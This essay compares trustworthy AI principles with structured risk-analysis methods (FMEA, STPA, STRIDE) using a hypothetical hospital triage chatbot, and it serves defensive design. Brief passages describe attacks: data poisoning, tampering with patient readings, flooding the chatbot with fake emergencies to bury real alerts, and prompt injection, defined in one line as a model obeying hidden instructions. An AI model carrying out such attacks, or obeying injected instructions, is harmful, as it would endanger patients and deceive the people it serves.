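# Trustworthy AI principles compared with structured risk analysis: the criticism, the reply and the evidence

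## What trustworthy AI principles and structured risk analysis are

Trustworthy AI principles are short public statements of the values that AI systems should respect, such as fairness, transparency and prevention of harm. Governments, companies and professional bodies have written most of them since 2016. Structured risk analysis is any fixed procedure in which a team describes a system, lists the ways it could cause harm, ranks them and assigns controls. These procedures come from safety engineering and software security, and engineers used them on spacecraft, power plants and computer networks before anyone tried them on AI. An organisation can use both principles and risk analysis, and the dispute is over how much each contributes to the design of an actual system.

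### The wave of principles documents

*Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a review of AI ethics guidelines from around the world, found 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The rest came from universities, charities, professional societies, international bodies, one trade union federation and one political party. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had its own document in the set. Four years later, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) gathered 200 documents from 37 countries.

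Jobin and colleagues sorted the documents' contents into eleven values. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (not doing harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence (doing good) appeared in 41, and freedom and autonomy in 34. Trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity were less common.

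The agreement is partly just in the wording. Under "transparency", some issuers want developers to disclose source code, while others want them to disclose the data they used, the system's limits or its funding. Data protection offices and non-profits mostly propose audits, while companies mostly propose technical tools. What issuers mean by privacy varies just as much. Corrêa and colleagues cite a 2018 Chinese white paper that accepts that AI may collect more information than people have consented to give, and an Indian discussion paper that calls for the whole population to understand enough to consent properly.

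The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, contains five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. G20 leaders welcomed a version of them within weeks. In 2024 the OECD revised the text, partly to cover misuse and to make sure people can override, repair or retire a system that behaves badly.

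### The European guidelines, from values to questions

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel, in June 2018. The group published draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines run in layers from the abstract to the fairly concrete. Trustworthy AI, in the top layer, is lawful, ethical and robust. Under "ethical" the group placed four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The last means, roughly, that people can find out how a system works and who answers for it. Then come seven requirements:

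- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and can step in;
- technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan;
- privacy and data governance: the developers protect personal data and look after its quality;
- transparency: people can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with an AI system;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities;
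- societal and environmental well-being: future generations and other living beings count too;
- accountability: somebody is responsible for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reviews of AI principles and found that each of these seven has a counterpart among the principles that recur across the reviews. The European set is therefore a reasonable example of AI principles in general.

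The bottom layer is a self-assessment questionnaire. The group piloted it in the second half of 2019, including fifty in-depth interviews at selected companies. It published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), in July 2020. Designers, data scientists, lawyers, managers and front-line staff are supposed to fill it in together for their own system, after assessing the system's impact on fundamental rights. The group's members do not guarantee that a system meets the seven requirements just because its makers have completed the questionnaire.

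A case from Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, illustrates the layers. Software in a hospital emergency department sorts arriving patients into low and high priority. Then an outbreak of respiratory disease hits older people hardest, and the arriving patients no longer resemble those in the data the developers used.

Fairness is one of the four principles and recurs in the seven requirements, but the expert group does not supply a definition of it. Its questionnaire asks whether the team considered other definitions before choosing its own, whether it consulted the communities affected, and whether it has a metric to test the definition it applies. This hospital could require the software to miss urgent cases equally often among old and young patients, or to give high priority to the same share of each group. In an outbreak that mostly makes old people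 ill, the software could in practice meet both requirements only by giving high priority to many young patients who do not need it, so somebody at the hospital has to choose between them. Specification is the step from a general principle to a requirement that an observer can check a system against, and here the group has left much of it to the people filling in the questionnaire.

The questionnaire also contains a good deal about risk. Under technical robustness the group asks whether the team has defined risk levels for each use, identified "the possible threats to the AI system" and considered particular attacks, such as data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data. It asks whether the team had people try to break in. An organisation that takes these questions seriously will therefore need some method of risk analysis, and the questions leave it free to pick one. (The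 EU's AI Act, a binding law, later built on the seven requirements and obliged the providers of high-risk systems to manage risk.)

### Where the form comes from

The practice of stating a handful of values comes from medicine. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) counted 47 principles across six prominent sets of AI principles and compared them with the four common in bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy (letting people decide for themselves) and justice. They chose bioethics because they saw it as the branch of applied ethics most like digital ethics, since both deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. The four principles fit well but didn't cover the difficulty of understanding how an AI system reaches its results or of knowing who is responsible for them, so they added a fifth, explicability.

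The expert group's four principles are similar. They include autonomy and explicability by name, prevention of harm is non-maleficence, and fairness is justice. Beneficence is not a separate principle, but the requirement on societal and environmental well-being partly covers it. Corrêa and colleagues found that most of the 200 documents they reviewed have the same foundation. They call it "principlism", the use of ethical principles to support claims about what people ought to do.

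Principles of this kind are usually presented without a ranking. The OECD, for instance, describes its five as complementary and asks governments to consider them as a whole, but gives no rule for resolving conflicts between them. In medicine, doctors and ethics committees weigh conflicting principles, but the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt has argued that AI development is too unlike medicine to borrow its principles-based approach successfully.

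### Hazards, threats and risks

Risk analysis starts from the harm and works back to the system. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends it, such as the triage software giving seriously ill patients low priority. A threat is a way someone could deliberately misuse or attack the system, such as altering a patient's readings to get that patient seen sooner. A risk is a hazard or threat combined with how likely it is to end in harm and how bad the harm would be. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, similarly divide the work into identifying sources of harm and then analysing their likelihood and severity.

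Usage is looser in practice. The expert group's "threats" include design faults and technical faults, which an engineer would normally put under hazards.

Safety engineering became a discipline around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many accidents and losses came from human factors and avoidable design flaws. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) tell this history in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* and describe a routine that most safety engineering methods share. A team describes the system, lists what can go wrong and who would suffer, and ranks the entries. It then assigns controls, which are changes that make a harm less likely or less severe, and checks whether they work. The team repeats the process when the system changes. The risk that remains after these steps is called residual risk, and it includes risk from scenarios nobody listed.

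FMEA, STPA and STRIDE are widely used methods of structured risk analysis. An FMEA team examines what the system does, an STPA team examines who controls what, and a STRIDE team examines where data travels. Only FMEA has its own scoring formula.

### FMEA

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, or FMEA, is a long-established method that engineers have applied to the space shuttle and to American nuclear power plants. It takes a system apart and examines the pieces one at a time. The team lists every function of the system, or every step of a process, and for each one identifies the failure modes, the ways in which it could go wrong. For each failure mode it writes down the effect and scores its severity from 1 to 10. It writes down the cause and scores how often the failure is likely to occur, again from 1 to 10. Then it notes the existing controls, meaning whatever might reveal the failure in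 time, and gives a third score for detection. The three scores multiply into the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. By convention, a high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in reverse, from least to most likely to be detected. Taken literally, their wording would give a failure higher priority for being easy to detect.

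An entry for the triage software might look like this, with invented scores. The function is to assign a priority to each arriving patient. The failure mode is a low rating for an older patient with a serious respiratory infection. The effect is late treatment and perhaps death, so severity is scored 9. The cause is that patients in the outbreak differ from those in the training data, and occurrence is scored 4. The only control is a monthly review of patient charts, which would find the error long after the damage, so detection is scored 7. The risk priority number is 9 × 4 × 7 = 252. If the hospital replaces the monthly review with a daily comparison of ratings and outcomes, the detection score might fall to 2 and the risk priority number to 72, although the failure would be just as severe and as frequent.

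Multiplication also lets a high score on one factor offset a low score on another. A nuisance with severity 4 that occurs very often (9) and is equally hard to detect (7) scores 252, the same as the failure that could kill someone.

### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method that NASA and the aviation and nuclear industries have used. It examines how the parts of a system interact, because a system can cause harm even when every part does what its designers intended. An STPA team models people and organisations as well as machinery, and examines the commands that pass between them. Rismani and colleagues set out four steps.

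1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The team names the stakeholders and what they value, and from that the losses it wants to prevent. It then identifies the hazards that could lead to those losses.
2. Model the control structure. Each controller sends control actions to something it controls and receives feedback from it.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. The team takes each control action and asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, to get it wrong or to time it badly.
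4. Identify loss scenarios, the chains of causes that could produce each unsafe control action.

In the emergency department, patients' lives and health are an obvious thing to protect. The software is a controller that sends priorities to the treatment queue and receives information about patients. One unsafe control action is not raising a patient's priority when the patient gets worse in the waiting room. In one possible loss scenario, nurses enter readings only on arrival because they assume the software monitors patients, while the developers assumed that nurses would enter new readings every half hour. An FMEA team going through the software function by function could easily miss this, because no component has broken and the problem comes from the different assumptions of nurses and developers.

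STPA produces a set of requirements for design, procedures, training and tests. It does not involve estimating how likely anything is, so a team that cannot meet all the requirements has to set priorities some other way, for example by the severity of the loss.

### STRIDE

Microsoft developed STRIDE for threat analysis, also called threat modelling, in software security. An analyst looks for actions that a malicious insider or outsider could take against a system. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen's *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* divides STRIDE into four steps.

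The analyst first draws a data flow diagram with four kinds of element: external entities such as users, processes that do the computing, data stores such as databases, and the data flows that connect them. The analyst also writes down the security assumptions, such as whether an attacker could listen in on the network. The analyst then matches each element with the kinds of attack that apply to it, from a list of six whose initials give the method its name.

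| Category | What the attacker does | Elements it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passes for a legitimate user or program | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Changes data or other resources without permission | Data flows, data stores, processes |
| Repudiation | Denies having carried out an action | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | Obtains private information | Data flows, data stores, processes |
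| Denial of service | Makes a resource unavailable to its users | Data flows, data stores, processes |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains access that the system normally withholds | Processes |

The third step uses a catalogue of twelve threat trees, diagrams that branch from a general attack into more specific ones. The analyst goes through the relevant trees, keeps the threats that could occur in this system and discards those that the assumptions rule out. The fourth step is to document the remaining threats, typically with a note on how the hospital, bank or publisher could prevent or detect each attack. Security requirements come from these notes. The four steps don't score the threats, so ranking them is a separate task. Analysts can still miss threats when they use the checklist, and students who used STRIDE in a trial by Scandariato and colleagues overlooked many.

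In the diagram of the triage software, one data flow carries a patient's readings from the bedside monitor to the software. Tampering is one of the categories that apply to data flows. The entry might describe an attacker with access to the hospital network who changes the readings in transit, so that a chosen patient receives high priority and others wait longer. A suitable control is a cryptographic signature on each message, which lets the software reject altered readings. Engineers can build this control and test whether it works.

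Critics of trustworthy AI principles argue that engineers cannot work out what to build from values such as fairness, because the documents that set out the principles "rarely provide operational detail" (*Building the ethical AI framework of the future*, 2026). They say structured risk analysis, which lists and ranks what can go wrong, leads to specific controls. Defenders reply that this analysis finds only threats that someone has already thought of, and that a table of failures or attacks cannot establish which losses matter.

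## The argument that principles do not settle engineering decisions

Critics of trustworthy AI principles argue that a team can accept every principle on a list and still not know which of two systems to build. They seldom object to fairness or to preventing harm. Their argument has four premises: the principles' words have several defensible meanings; each step from a principle to a requirement needs its own justification; the principles conflict and are not ranked; and a developer who breaks them usually faces no penalty. The first three premises are about what an engineer can work out from the text. The fourth is about motive and could hold even if the principles were perfectly precise.

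A hypothetical hospital chatbot illustrates these premises. In one week, patients send it 10,000 messages, of which 100 describe real emergencies. The software gives each message an urgency score and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold. The developers can choose between two thresholds. Threshold A misses 10 emergencies and raises 200 false alarms, while threshold B misses 2 emergencies and raises 1,500 false alarms. The hospital managers' only instruction to the developers is to prevent harm.

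A developer could cite that instruction to defend either setting. B leaves fewer seriously ill people without an answer, while A frightens fewer healthy people and takes less of the nurses' time, which other patients need.

### Words with several meanings

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts". People interpret such concepts through their political and philosophical beliefs, so sincere and reasonable people arrive at different requirements.

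In the chatbot example, the disagreement over fairness follows from arithmetic. Suppose that patients over 70 send 2,000 of the messages and have 60 of the emergencies, while everyone else sends 8,000 and has 40. Suppose also that setting A treats both groups alike in one obvious sense, because it finds 90% of the emergencies in each and raises false alarms on about 2% of each group's other messages.

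| Patients | Messages | Emergencies | Emergencies found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | 2,000 | 60 | 54 | 39 | 58% |
| 70 and under | 8,000 | 40 | 36 | 161 | 18% |

More than half of the alerts about older patients are correct, compared with less than a fifth of those about younger patients. A busy nurse who notices this will open the older patients' alerts first. The developers could make the alerts equally reliable by raising the threshold for younger patients, but the chatbot would then miss more of their emergencies. *In defense of ethical guidelines* (Lundgren, 2023) gives the general result that if a condition is more common in one group than in another, and nobody can predict it perfectly, some sensible measures of fairness cannot all hold at once.

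Other words on the lists are just as vague. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, points out that the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. The Montreal principles commit AI developers to the well-being of all sentient creatures, but Munn observes that computing supports human communication and trade while its carbon emissions damage other species. He suspects that companies exploit the vagueness, since they can design the product first and then pick a definition of "justice" that fits it.

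Vagueness also makes agreement easier. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) remark that nearly everyone can endorse "the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to almost nothing. They contrast it with some companies' promise not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. An outsider can check that promise and hold a company to it, but it covers one sector and many people reject it. Whittlestone and colleagues are also unsure how much the overlap between documents proves, since the groups that wrote them may have read the same papers.

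Raphael Max made the same complaint in 2026, after the lists had multiplied, that people mistake agreement on labels for agreement on content. Max proposes a test that a norm is useful for criticism only if it specifies what would satisfy it and what would breach it. "Prevent harm" fails this test in the chatbot case because neither setting clearly breaches it.

### From a principle to a requirement

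Suppose the hospital's managers agree that preventing harm means getting timely attention to patients in an emergency, and write a requirement that the chatbot flag at least 95% of emergencies. The developers can now test each setting against that requirement. Setting A flags 90% and fails, while setting B flags 98% and passes.

Mittelstadt objects that the managers made two choices in turning the principle into a requirement, and that agreement on the principle supports neither. They could have put the fewest deaths ahead of the fastest attention, by weighting a heart attack above a broken wrist. They could also have written 90% or 99% instead of 95%, and nothing in the 60 documents in which Jobin and colleagues found a commitment to preventing harm supports the figure they chose. In Mittelstadt's scheme, people translate high-level principles into mid-level norms and those norms into low-level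 requirements, and must make a new value judgement at each stage.

The argument is hard to dispute, but it proves less than it may seem to. Any general aim leaves engineering decisions open, including "make the system safe", which is where a risk analyst starts. Principles leave decisions open in medicine too. Mittelstadt reports that doctors and hospitals seldom appeal to high-level principles when they decide about a patient. They rely instead on hospital policies and precedents that doctors, committees and courts worked out over a long time.

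So the real question is whether AI developers have anything comparable to fill the gap with, and Mittelstadt lists four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

- A common aim. Doctors work for the patient's health and owe the patient a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the patient's interests first. Companies that develop AI owe that duty mainly to their shareholders.
- A professional history. Medical codes have changed in response to scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such record of what a good practitioner does.
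- Tested methods of translation, such as ethics review committees and accreditation. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities.
- Accountability. A negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice claim. In most countries a software engineer needs no licence.

The comparison works better for some AI systems than for others. The nurses who read the chatbot's alerts do have licences, and the hospital has policies on urgent cases that the developers could adopt. A company that sorts job applications has much less to draw on.

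### Conflicts without a ranking

Whittlestone and colleagues use the word "tension" for any conflict between important values or goals where it appears necessary to give up one to get the other. Their example comes from a UK House of Lords committee, which declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Some software diagnoses illness more accurately than doctors but can't give such an explanation. Applied literally, the committee's rule would keep that software out of hospitals, and more patients would die. The committee in effect ranked explanation above benefit without discussing this harm.

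In *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges* (2021), Petersen suggests that accuracy, privacy, non-discrimination and transparency may also conflict, for instance when judges use algorithms in sentencing. A principle can even conflict with itself. The chatbot's developers have to weigh harm from missed emergencies against harm from false alarms, and both fall under "prevent harm".

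Whittlestone and colleagues stress that many tensions are contingent, meaning that they come from current technology or institutions and someone may find a way around them. For example, a more accurate chatbot would miss fewer emergencies and raise fewer false alarms. The researchers therefore want people to study tensions in real cases, such as the one Google DeepMind faced at the Royal Free Hospital between patients' privacy and earlier diagnosis of kidney injury. They still see principles as useful as a checklist of things to consider and as a basis for later standards, but they worry that a list of principles looks like the outcome of a debate that its writers have only postponed.

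A group could partly rank its principles by ruling out certain uses of AI whatever the benefits, and the European expert group nearly did. *No red lines* (Klöver and Fanta, 2019) reports that the group asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who was a member, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define these "red lines". After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines, which instead describe tensions between principles that developers should weigh and document.

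In slides for a European Parliament panel in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) complained that the concrete recommendations had no real normative substance left, and added that sometimes no ethically acceptable trade-off is available. In an op-ed the following month, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre extracted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* (2019), he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

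These accounts come mostly from people who lost the argument inside the group. A consumer representative blamed the deletion on the lobby association Digitaleurope, whose head declined to comment. Still, the deletion itself is documented, and the group's composition is consistent with the accounts, since 23 of its 52 members came from companies and, by Metzinger's count, four were philosophers. Metzinger also called the guidelines the best text in the world on the subject and an excellent first step.

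The episode complicates the critics' case. A ban on scoring citizens is a principle, and it would have settled some engineering decisions because nobody could have built such a system. The vagueness of the final text was therefore partly a result of negotiation. Red lines would not have helped with the chatbot, though, because most design choices are between two permissible systems.

### No penalty for a breach

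The European guidelines were voluntary, so companies could ignore them without legal consequences. Metzinger calls the use of ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace regulation "ethics washing". Munn calls principles "toothless" and argues that writing them does damage by diverting money and expertise from something more effective.

Professional bodies can do little to enforce their codes. The ACM and the IEEE, the large associations for computing and electrical engineers, can expel a member who breaks their codes, but the member can go on working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, which found that simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference where organisations had built them into their culture and enforced them. An experiment with the ACM's own code also found little effect on engineers' decisions.

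Lundgren replies that enforcement is somebody else's job. Legislators can write guidelines into law, and manufacturers can certify that they follow a standard, as they do with the CE mark on products sold in Europe. This reply seems right but incomplete. The EU has since passed the AI Act, so the premise that companies can ignore principles without penalty will be weaker in Europe once the duties for high-risk systems apply. The premise also gives little reason to prefer risk analysis, because a company that voluntarily fills in a hazard table and then ignores it faces no penalty either. Aircraft makers take hazard analysis seriously partly because regulators demand it, and regulators could demand evidence of fairness too.

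### Dobbe's case for system safety

The four premises do not show that risk analysis would do better, and the critics of principles mostly recommend other things. Mittelstadt wants licences for developers of high-risk AI, clearer accountability and more case studies of systems in commercial use. Munn proposes looking beyond the product to the inequalities and the concentration of power around it. Munn also proposes a narrower focus on audits, accuracy and documents that record where a dataset came from and what it is fit for.

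*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) makes the positive argument for risk analysis. It applies to AI the work of Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA. Leveson sees safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system in use and not to any single part. Reliable components are therefore not enough to make a system safe, and a system with unreliable components can still be safe if something catches their failures.

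Dobbe illustrates this with software that predicts where crime will occur. Developers can adjust the model until its output passes a test for bias. But if officers already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next version. The discrimination comes from the loop between the software and the police, and a developer who examines only the model will not find it. This is also a criticism of how engineers usually implement principles, which is to turn fairness into a property of the model and measure that.

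A team that follows Dobbe's approach defines the system to include the people who use it and the conditions they work in. It identifies the hazards, turns each one into a constraint, and makes somebody responsible for enforcing it. A constraint is a limit on design or operation that keeps the system out of the hazardous state. The control that enforces it might be a fail-safe in the software, a rule about when staff may rely on the system, or a workplace where people report problems without fear of blame. Systems tend to become riskier over time, especially under pressure to cut costs, so the team also needs audits and incident reports to detect when a control has stopped working.

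Leveson wrote in 2012 that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. This supports Dobbe's emphasis on working out what a system must never do before building it. But hazard analysis also produces requirements, and they can be just as incomplete.

### A hazard analysis of the chatbot

Dobbe sets out four conditions that must hold for a person or machine to control a process safely. Applied to the hospital, they lead to four questions.

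- **Goal:** what must the system never do? The team writes that no message about an emergency may wait more than fifteen minutes for a nurse.
- **Action:** can the people in control affect the outcome? The nurses can read 500 alerts a week. Setting A sends them 290, which is 90 real emergencies and 200 false alarms. Setting B sends them 1,598.
- **Observability:** can they tell what state the system is in? A nurse sees the alerts and never sees the emergencies that the chatbot missed. Under setting A the nurses have time for another 210 messages. If they spent it on a random sample of unflagged messages, they would find a missed emergency about once every five weeks. The team does better to compare the chatbot's log with the hospital's emergency admissions.
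- **Model:** does their picture of the process match reality? The developers assumed that a nurse reads every alert. The nurses assumed that a message without an alert could wait.

Under the action condition, setting B is far more dangerous than setting A, although it looked like the cautious choice. If nurses open alerts in the order they arrive, they will get through 31% of B's alerts, and so will read about 31 of the 98 emergencies it flags. The other 67 will stay unread in the queue.

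Once the team knows the limit, it can look for a design that stays within it. Setting B flags everything that A flags, plus 1,308 further messages, 8 of them real emergencies. The chatbot could reply to each of those 1,308 messages with a short question about symptoms, and alert a nurse if the answer is worrying or doesn't arrive within five minutes. Suppose this step alerts nurses to 7 of the 8 emergencies and 150 of the 1,300 false alarms. The nurses then receive 447 alerts in total.

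| Design | Alerts per week | Emergencies flagged | Emergencies a nurse reads | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 290 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Setting B | 1,598 | 98 | about 31 | about 69 |
| Setting B with a follow-up question | 447 | 97 | 97 | 3 |
| Setting B with more than three times the nursing time | 1,598 | 98 | 98 | 2 |

The figures for the follow-up question are also invented, and a real follow-up question might work much worse, so the team would have to test it. But the team arrived at the design through the analysis, and "prevent harm" would not have led them to it.

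A defender of principles can fairly reply that "prevent harm" does rule out setting B once everyone knows that the nurses can't keep up. The principle is the reason to reject B, but it applies only because the analysis showed that the nurses can't keep up. Max argues more generally that ethical claims about AI depend on assumptions about feasibility, incentives, measurement and how people will respond, which writers on ethics often leave unstated. A detailed questionnaire might have prompted the developers to ask about staffing, but a two-word instruction gave them no reason to.

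Even with the table, the managers still have to decide whether missing three emergencies a week with the follow-up question is acceptable when the hospital could pay for enough nurses to use setting B and miss two. Those nurses would have to read 1,151 more alerts a week to catch that one extra emergency, and they could be treating other patients instead. It may also matter who the three patients are. If they are mostly people who misread the follow-up question because they know little of the language, some will call the design unfair, even though it misses the fewest emergencies possible with the present staff.

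Dobbe accepts that hazard analysis also involves such decisions. Its methods require people to build formal models, and so always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships". Dobbe therefore wants vulnerable people to have a say in the design and the controls. Dobbe also thinks it naive to expect the methods to transfer easily to AI, because AI's flexibility makes it hard to model a process well. The chapter draws its evidence from accidents and from experience in fields such as aviation. It does not compare AI teams that used the methods with teams that did not.

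### Aims, criticism and professional culture

Lundgren's main reply to Munn is that critics expect guidelines to provide a complete product design, which is not their purpose. A guideline is adequate if someone who is not an ethicist can tell whether a developer has met each requirement. It can leave the method to the developer, which Lundgren considers an advantage because a guideline tied to one technical solution would go out of date.

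The examples come from guidelines that Lundgren co-wrote, which contain seven high-level principles and more than 70 requirements under them. One requirement is that developers balance how well a system performs against how well people can explain its decisions, depending on the context. Accuracy may matter more in health care, and explanation more in policing. Where measures of fairness conflict, Lundgren says developers should choose one, apply it and tell people which they chose. On this view, the general principle is useful because it is indeterminate. It identifies the value that all the measures are meant to capture and leaves the choice of measure to people who know the setting.

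For the chatbot, this would be a real improvement on "prevent harm". The hospital would have to write down that it had chosen setting A, that it expected to miss 10 emergencies in 100, and why. A patients' group could read that and object. But the requirement would not determine which setting the hospital should choose, and the developers could have documented setting B just as correctly without finding out about the nurses. A reader probably could not always tell whether a developer had met such a requirement either, because two reasonable people could disagree about whether a trade-off is "appropriately" balanced. Lundgren accepts that some room for interpretation remains, and relies on a reasonable standard of judgement.

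Lundgren also suggests handling disagreement about a concept by applying its strictest version. This works for privacy in many products, where users lose little if less data is collected. It works badly for the chatbot, because the strictest reading of "do not miss emergencies" leads to setting B, which is the worst option in the table with the present staff. Lundgren argues that openness lets people avoid a product if they dislike its developers' choices, but concedes that this helps less when the available products are similar. Patients usually have no choice of hospital chatbot.

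Lundgren agrees with Munn that high-level principles alone don't give enough guidance. Their remaining disagreement is largely about which documents count. Munn's criticism is fair to a one-page list of values but not to a guideline with 70 requirements. Defence organisations are also moving towards more detailed guidance. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) discusses their guidance on putting their AI principles into practice, and the trade-offs between values that this involves.

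Principles give people grounds for criticising a specification, which the specification itself cannot provide. Suppose the hospital adopts the 95% requirement and the chatbot meets it, but nearly all the emergencies it misses involve patients who write in a second language. A critic who calls this result unfair is appealing to a principle outside the requirement. Max's test still applies, because the critic has to explain what a fair result would be.

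Another defence is that principles can shape a profession's culture. No set of rules covers every decision, and people who have absorbed a principle may act on it where no rule applies. They may also follow the rules more willingly. A doctor who cares about patients' autonomy will check that a patient has understood the options, while one who believes that the doctor knows best may only collect a signature on the consent form. Mittelstadt describes how the American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, took a paternalistic view of the doctor's duties, and how respect for autonomy grew later. But that change took more than a century and came with scandals, new laws and ethics committees, so it is hard to say how much of it the principles produced. The research on codes suggests that a principle without enforcement would have achieved little.

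### Principles inside an assurance case

In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Porter, Habli and colleagues try to make principles precise with the assurance case, a tool from safety engineering. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system will be acceptably safe in a particular setting. The writer divides the main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that a reader can inspect. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted such cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform.

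Porter and colleagues replace "safe" with "ethically acceptable". The use of a system is ethically acceptable if the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it in the intended setting. To show this, a team using their template, PRAISE, makes arguments for four principles. For beneficence, the team shows who gains from the system and how. For non-maleficence, it shows that it has managed the risks of unjustified harm. For respect for human autonomy, it shows that any limits on people's control over their lives are tolerable. Each of these three arguments produces a table, and the argument for justice uses all three tables to show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed. Transparency supports all four arguments, because readers need enough information to judge the claims.

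This partly ranks the principles, since justice sits above the other three and is used to judge whether their combined results are acceptable. Risk analysis also has a definite place, because Porter and colleagues regard safety as one part of ethics and would include an ordinary hazard analysis in the evidence for non-maleficence.

Their example is an imaginary robot taxi service in a city centre. Passengers gain mobility, local residents may get cleaner air, and the operator makes money. The team must then ask who bears the remaining risk, and whether those people also share in the benefits. In the hospital's case, the benefits table would list faster help for most patients with an emergency and less reading for the nurses. The risk table would list three missed emergencies a week and the groups of patients most likely to be affected. To satisfy the principle of justice, the hospital would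 have to argue that those patients could not reasonably object. If most of them had misread the follow-up question, the argument would look weak, and the hospital might add a translated version or a telephone number.

The template thus answers several of Munn's complaints, and Porter and colleagues claim "some immunity" from them. It includes definitions for contested terms and a place to argue about trade-offs, and it allows the detailed work on datasets that Munn prefers. Porter and colleagues don't consider the four principles sufficient for an acceptable system, or even necessary, since other approaches could also work. They warn against using the template as a checklist, and they want the people affected to help fill it in.

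Much now depends on how people interpret "reasonably", as it did before on how they interpreted "fair". A manager and a patient could agree on every number in the three tables and still disagree about whether the patient may reasonably object to a system that misses three emergencies a week. But they would be disagreeing about a stated number, for a named group of patients, and could see the alternatives. Porter and colleagues present the template as a conceptual model and don't describe how a team would carry out the analysis at each stage, so the robot taxi example can't show whether real teams would make their disagreements this specific.

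## The argument that threat analysis finds only known threats

Defenders of trustworthy AI principles object that threat analysis finds only known threats, and that a long list of threats can reassure people more than it should. The hospital's hazard analysis, for example, led to a better chatbot because someone on the team asked how many alerts the nurses could read. If nobody had asked, the table would have looked just as complete.

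The objection is partly right. How much it matters depends on why a threat is missing from the list.

### Three reasons why a threat is missing

Suppose the hospital has adopted the follow-up question. The chatbot then sends the nurses 447 alerts a week, and they have time to read 500.

An overlooked threat is one that a team misses even though a published catalogue lists it. For example, an attacker sends a nurse a fake login page, steals the nurse's password and reads patients' messages. Any catalogue of attacks includes phishing, so a team that missed this threat could have found it by looking it up. Teams also overlook familiar hazards. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) followed two hospital teams that used FMEA to study antibiotic treatment. Both teams left out missed doses, the failure that staff had reported most often.

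A derivable threat is one that no catalogue lists but that a careful team could work out from a description of the system. Suppose somebody sends the chatbot enough invented emergencies to set off another 553 alerts in a week. The nurses now have 1,000 alerts and time to read 500, so if they open them in order of arrival, about half of the real emergencies go unread. No catalogue lists how many alerts the nurses at this hospital can read, but anyone who knows that number and the number of alerts can see the problem.

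An indescribable threat is one that nobody can yet put into words, because it depends on something not yet discovered or invented. Examples can only be given in hindsight. A security team in 2005 could hardly have listed prompt injection, in which a language model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a text it reads. No software in use at the time worked that way. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe many automated systems as working in an "open context", surroundings that nobody can specify completely. The surroundings may also change after the designers have finished, so even a complete list could go out of date.

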